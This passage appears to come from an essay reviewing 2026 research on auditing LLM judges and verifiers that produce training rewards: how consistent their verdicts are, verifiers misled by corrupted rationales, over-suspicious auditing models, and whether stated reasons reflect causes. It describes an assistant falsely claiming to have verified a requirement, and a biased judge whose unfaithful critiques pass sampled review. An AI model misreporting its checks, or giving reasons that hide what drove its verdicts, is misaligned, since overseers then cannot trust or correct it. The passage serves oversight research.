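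The last row shows that each judge, given the same pair three times, made the same decision every time on fewer than a third of the pairs. An auditor could therefore read an excellent rationale and still have little idea what the judge would decide if it ran again. A judge that saw both versions at once and had to choose one was more consistent (70.2%) and more accurate (85.1%), but the reviewers didn't assess its rationales.

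### Using a second model as the auditor

The human panel that supplied preferences for the drama study spent about five minutes on each comparison. At that speed, reviewing 100,000 verdicts would take people more than 8,000 hours, so developers will want another model to do most of the reviewing.

Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, studied how a verifier uses the rationale that accompanies an answer. In their system, DeepSeek's model first answered a question from several documents, then acted as the verifier, checking whether the documents supported the answer. On 400 questions, they changed only the rationale and kept the documents and answer the same. Some changes were neutral paraphrases, while others introduced an error, such as a wrong name or date, or an argument for a different answer.

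When the prompt asked only whether the documents supported the answer, errors in the rationale changed the verifier's decision in 10% to 22% of cases, while paraphrases changed it in at most 2.5%. When the prompt also told the verifier to check the rationale, the errors changed 34% to 55% of decisions.

Rejecting an answer because its rationale is wrong may be reasonable, but an auditor needs to know separately whether the answer is right and whether the rationale is. On 100 of the questions, Zhang and Wu had the verifier check whether the documents supported the answer, whether the rationale agreed with them, and whether to approve the whole output. When a name or similar detail in the rationale had been swapped, the verifier marked 90% of the answers as supported but approved only 12% of the rationales and 12% of the whole outputs. A developer would need this distinction because a right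 verdict with a false critique can still serve as a reward, even though it shows a problem with the judge.

The verifier also accepted some rationales that it should have rejected. Two human annotators checked 50 cases, one of them without seeing the verifier's decisions. The verifier had accepted a corrupted rationale in 10 of these cases, and the annotator who hadn't seen its decisions rejected or marked as unclear 9 of those 10. Zhang and Wu deliberately chose revealing cases for this sample, so it can't be used to estimate how often the verifier makes such mistakes.

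An auditing model can also be too suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models accept or reject restaurant recommendations from an AI assistant. Each of the 19 tasks listed several requirements, such as good food at a low price, and supplied customer reviews. In half of the cases, the recommended restaurant broke exactly one requirement, and one of the reviews always revealed this. The study varied only the assistant's description of its checking, which could be missing, a short summary, or a detailed account of each step. The most elaborate version falsely claimed to have verified the broken requirement.

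The models caught more than 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail, despite false claims of verification, and named the right requirement in 98% of those rejections. But longer descriptions made some models reject more good recommendations. In the most affected model, the false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%. The increase was mostly in the three open-weight models, and the two Claude Opus models barely changed.

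If a share w of a judge's verdicts is wrong, and the auditing model rejects a share h of the wrong verdicts and f of the right ones, then:

share of rejections that are justified = w · h / (w · h + (1 − w) · f)

Suppose 20% of the verdicts are wrong and the auditor rejects all of them. If the auditor also rejects 58% of the correct verdicts, only 30% of the auditor's rejections are justified. If the auditor rejects 96% of the correct verdicts, that share falls to 21%, barely above the 20% expected from rejecting verdicts at random.

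In one version of the task, the reviews didn't say which restaurant they described, and about 60% of the false rejections cited this problem. Labelling each review with its restaurant sharply reduced false rejections, but some models still rejected good recommendations more often as the descriptions grew longer. The equivalent for a critique is to state which response each quotation comes from. Chen and colleagues always displayed the evidence of the error, so their results don't show how these models handle faults that require outside knowledge.

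Neither study tested whether an auditing model can tell which of the stated reasons mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, did this for step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. They stopped a solution before and after each step, had the model finish it 50 times from each point, and counted how often it reached its original answer:

importance of a step = P(original answer | text including the step) − P(original answer | text before the step)

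A step counted as consequential if they were confident that it changed this probability by more than 10 percentage points. In one solution, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake, in sentences that look almost equally important. The first check had no effect, but the second led it to find an error in the position of a point and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

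Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the consequential steps by reading the text. Larger models did better than a baseline based on how common such steps were, but fell far short of the best score possible given the measurement noise. A critic trained for the task came close to that limit on solutions with wrong answers but did poorly on solutions with right ones.

If critiques are similar, a model that reads "Response B blames distance from the Sun" and "Response B is too brief" can't reliably identify which complaint decided the verdict. A person would probably have the same difficulty, because the text doesn't contain the answer. Developers could apply the resampling method to judges that write their critiques before their verdicts. A ten-sentence critique would require about 500 continuations, which is too many to run for every verdict but feasible for a sample.

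### Judging the reasons a judge gives

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Follow the Norm* that accountability doesn't depend on knowing what produced a verdict. In the account they adopt, an actor is accountable when it has to explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can ask questions and pass judgment. The forum can't observe the actor's thinking, so it judges the explanation. Because an AI system has no legal personhood, they propose treating it as a stand-in for an actor and its rationale as the explanation. They argue that even a post-hoc rationale shows which norms the system prioritises and can help auditors trace harmful behaviour to training data.

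Their experiment gives this some support. They trained small models on everyday social rules, either as written or reversed, and gave them 100 moral dilemmas. Models trained on the reversed rules justified their choices with self-interest, while the untrained versions usually appealed to safety and openness. The rationales therefore reflected a difference in training. However, the experiment didn't involve judges or training rewards, and the result could have occurred even if the reasons hadn't caused the choices.

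The argument works well when someone can challenge a single verdict. Suppose a company uses a judge to grade contractors' answers, and a contractor gets a low mark with a critique that says she gave the Earth's tilt as 32.4 degrees. She can point out that she wrote 23.4. If the company has to withdraw any verdict whose stated reasons are wrong, it must withdraw this one whether or not the misreading caused the low mark. Courts and employers also hold people to reasons they came up with after making up their minds.

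Auditing a verdict through its written critique works much less well when the verdict is a training reward. In the usual schemes, the policy receives only the number, so it can't dispute the reasons. Reviewers can dispute them on its behalf, but the judge doesn't have to apply the reasons they approve to the next comparison. Reviewers also have to act before the policy trains on the verdict, because withdrawing the reward afterwards doesn't undo its effect on the policy.

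The invented judge described earlier always prefers the longer answer and is wrong in 200 of 1,000 comparisons. A forum that reviews a random 5% will see about 10 of the wrong verdicts. Even if it reverses all 10, the longer answer still gets the higher reward in 990 comparisons, so the training hardly changes. Judges that follow a date label without mentioning it would pass this kind of review just as easily.

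Developers can make the stated reasons binding by calculating the reward from them, though a biased judge can still choose reasons that suit its preference. They can also treat each reason as a rule and check whether the judge applies it consistently. If the critiques cite factual errors as the reason answers lose, auditors can search for comparisons where only the winning answer contains a factual error. They don't need to know what caused any verdict to do this. In the invented example, the search could find as many as 200 verdicts that break the judge's stated rule, and the longer answer won in all of them.
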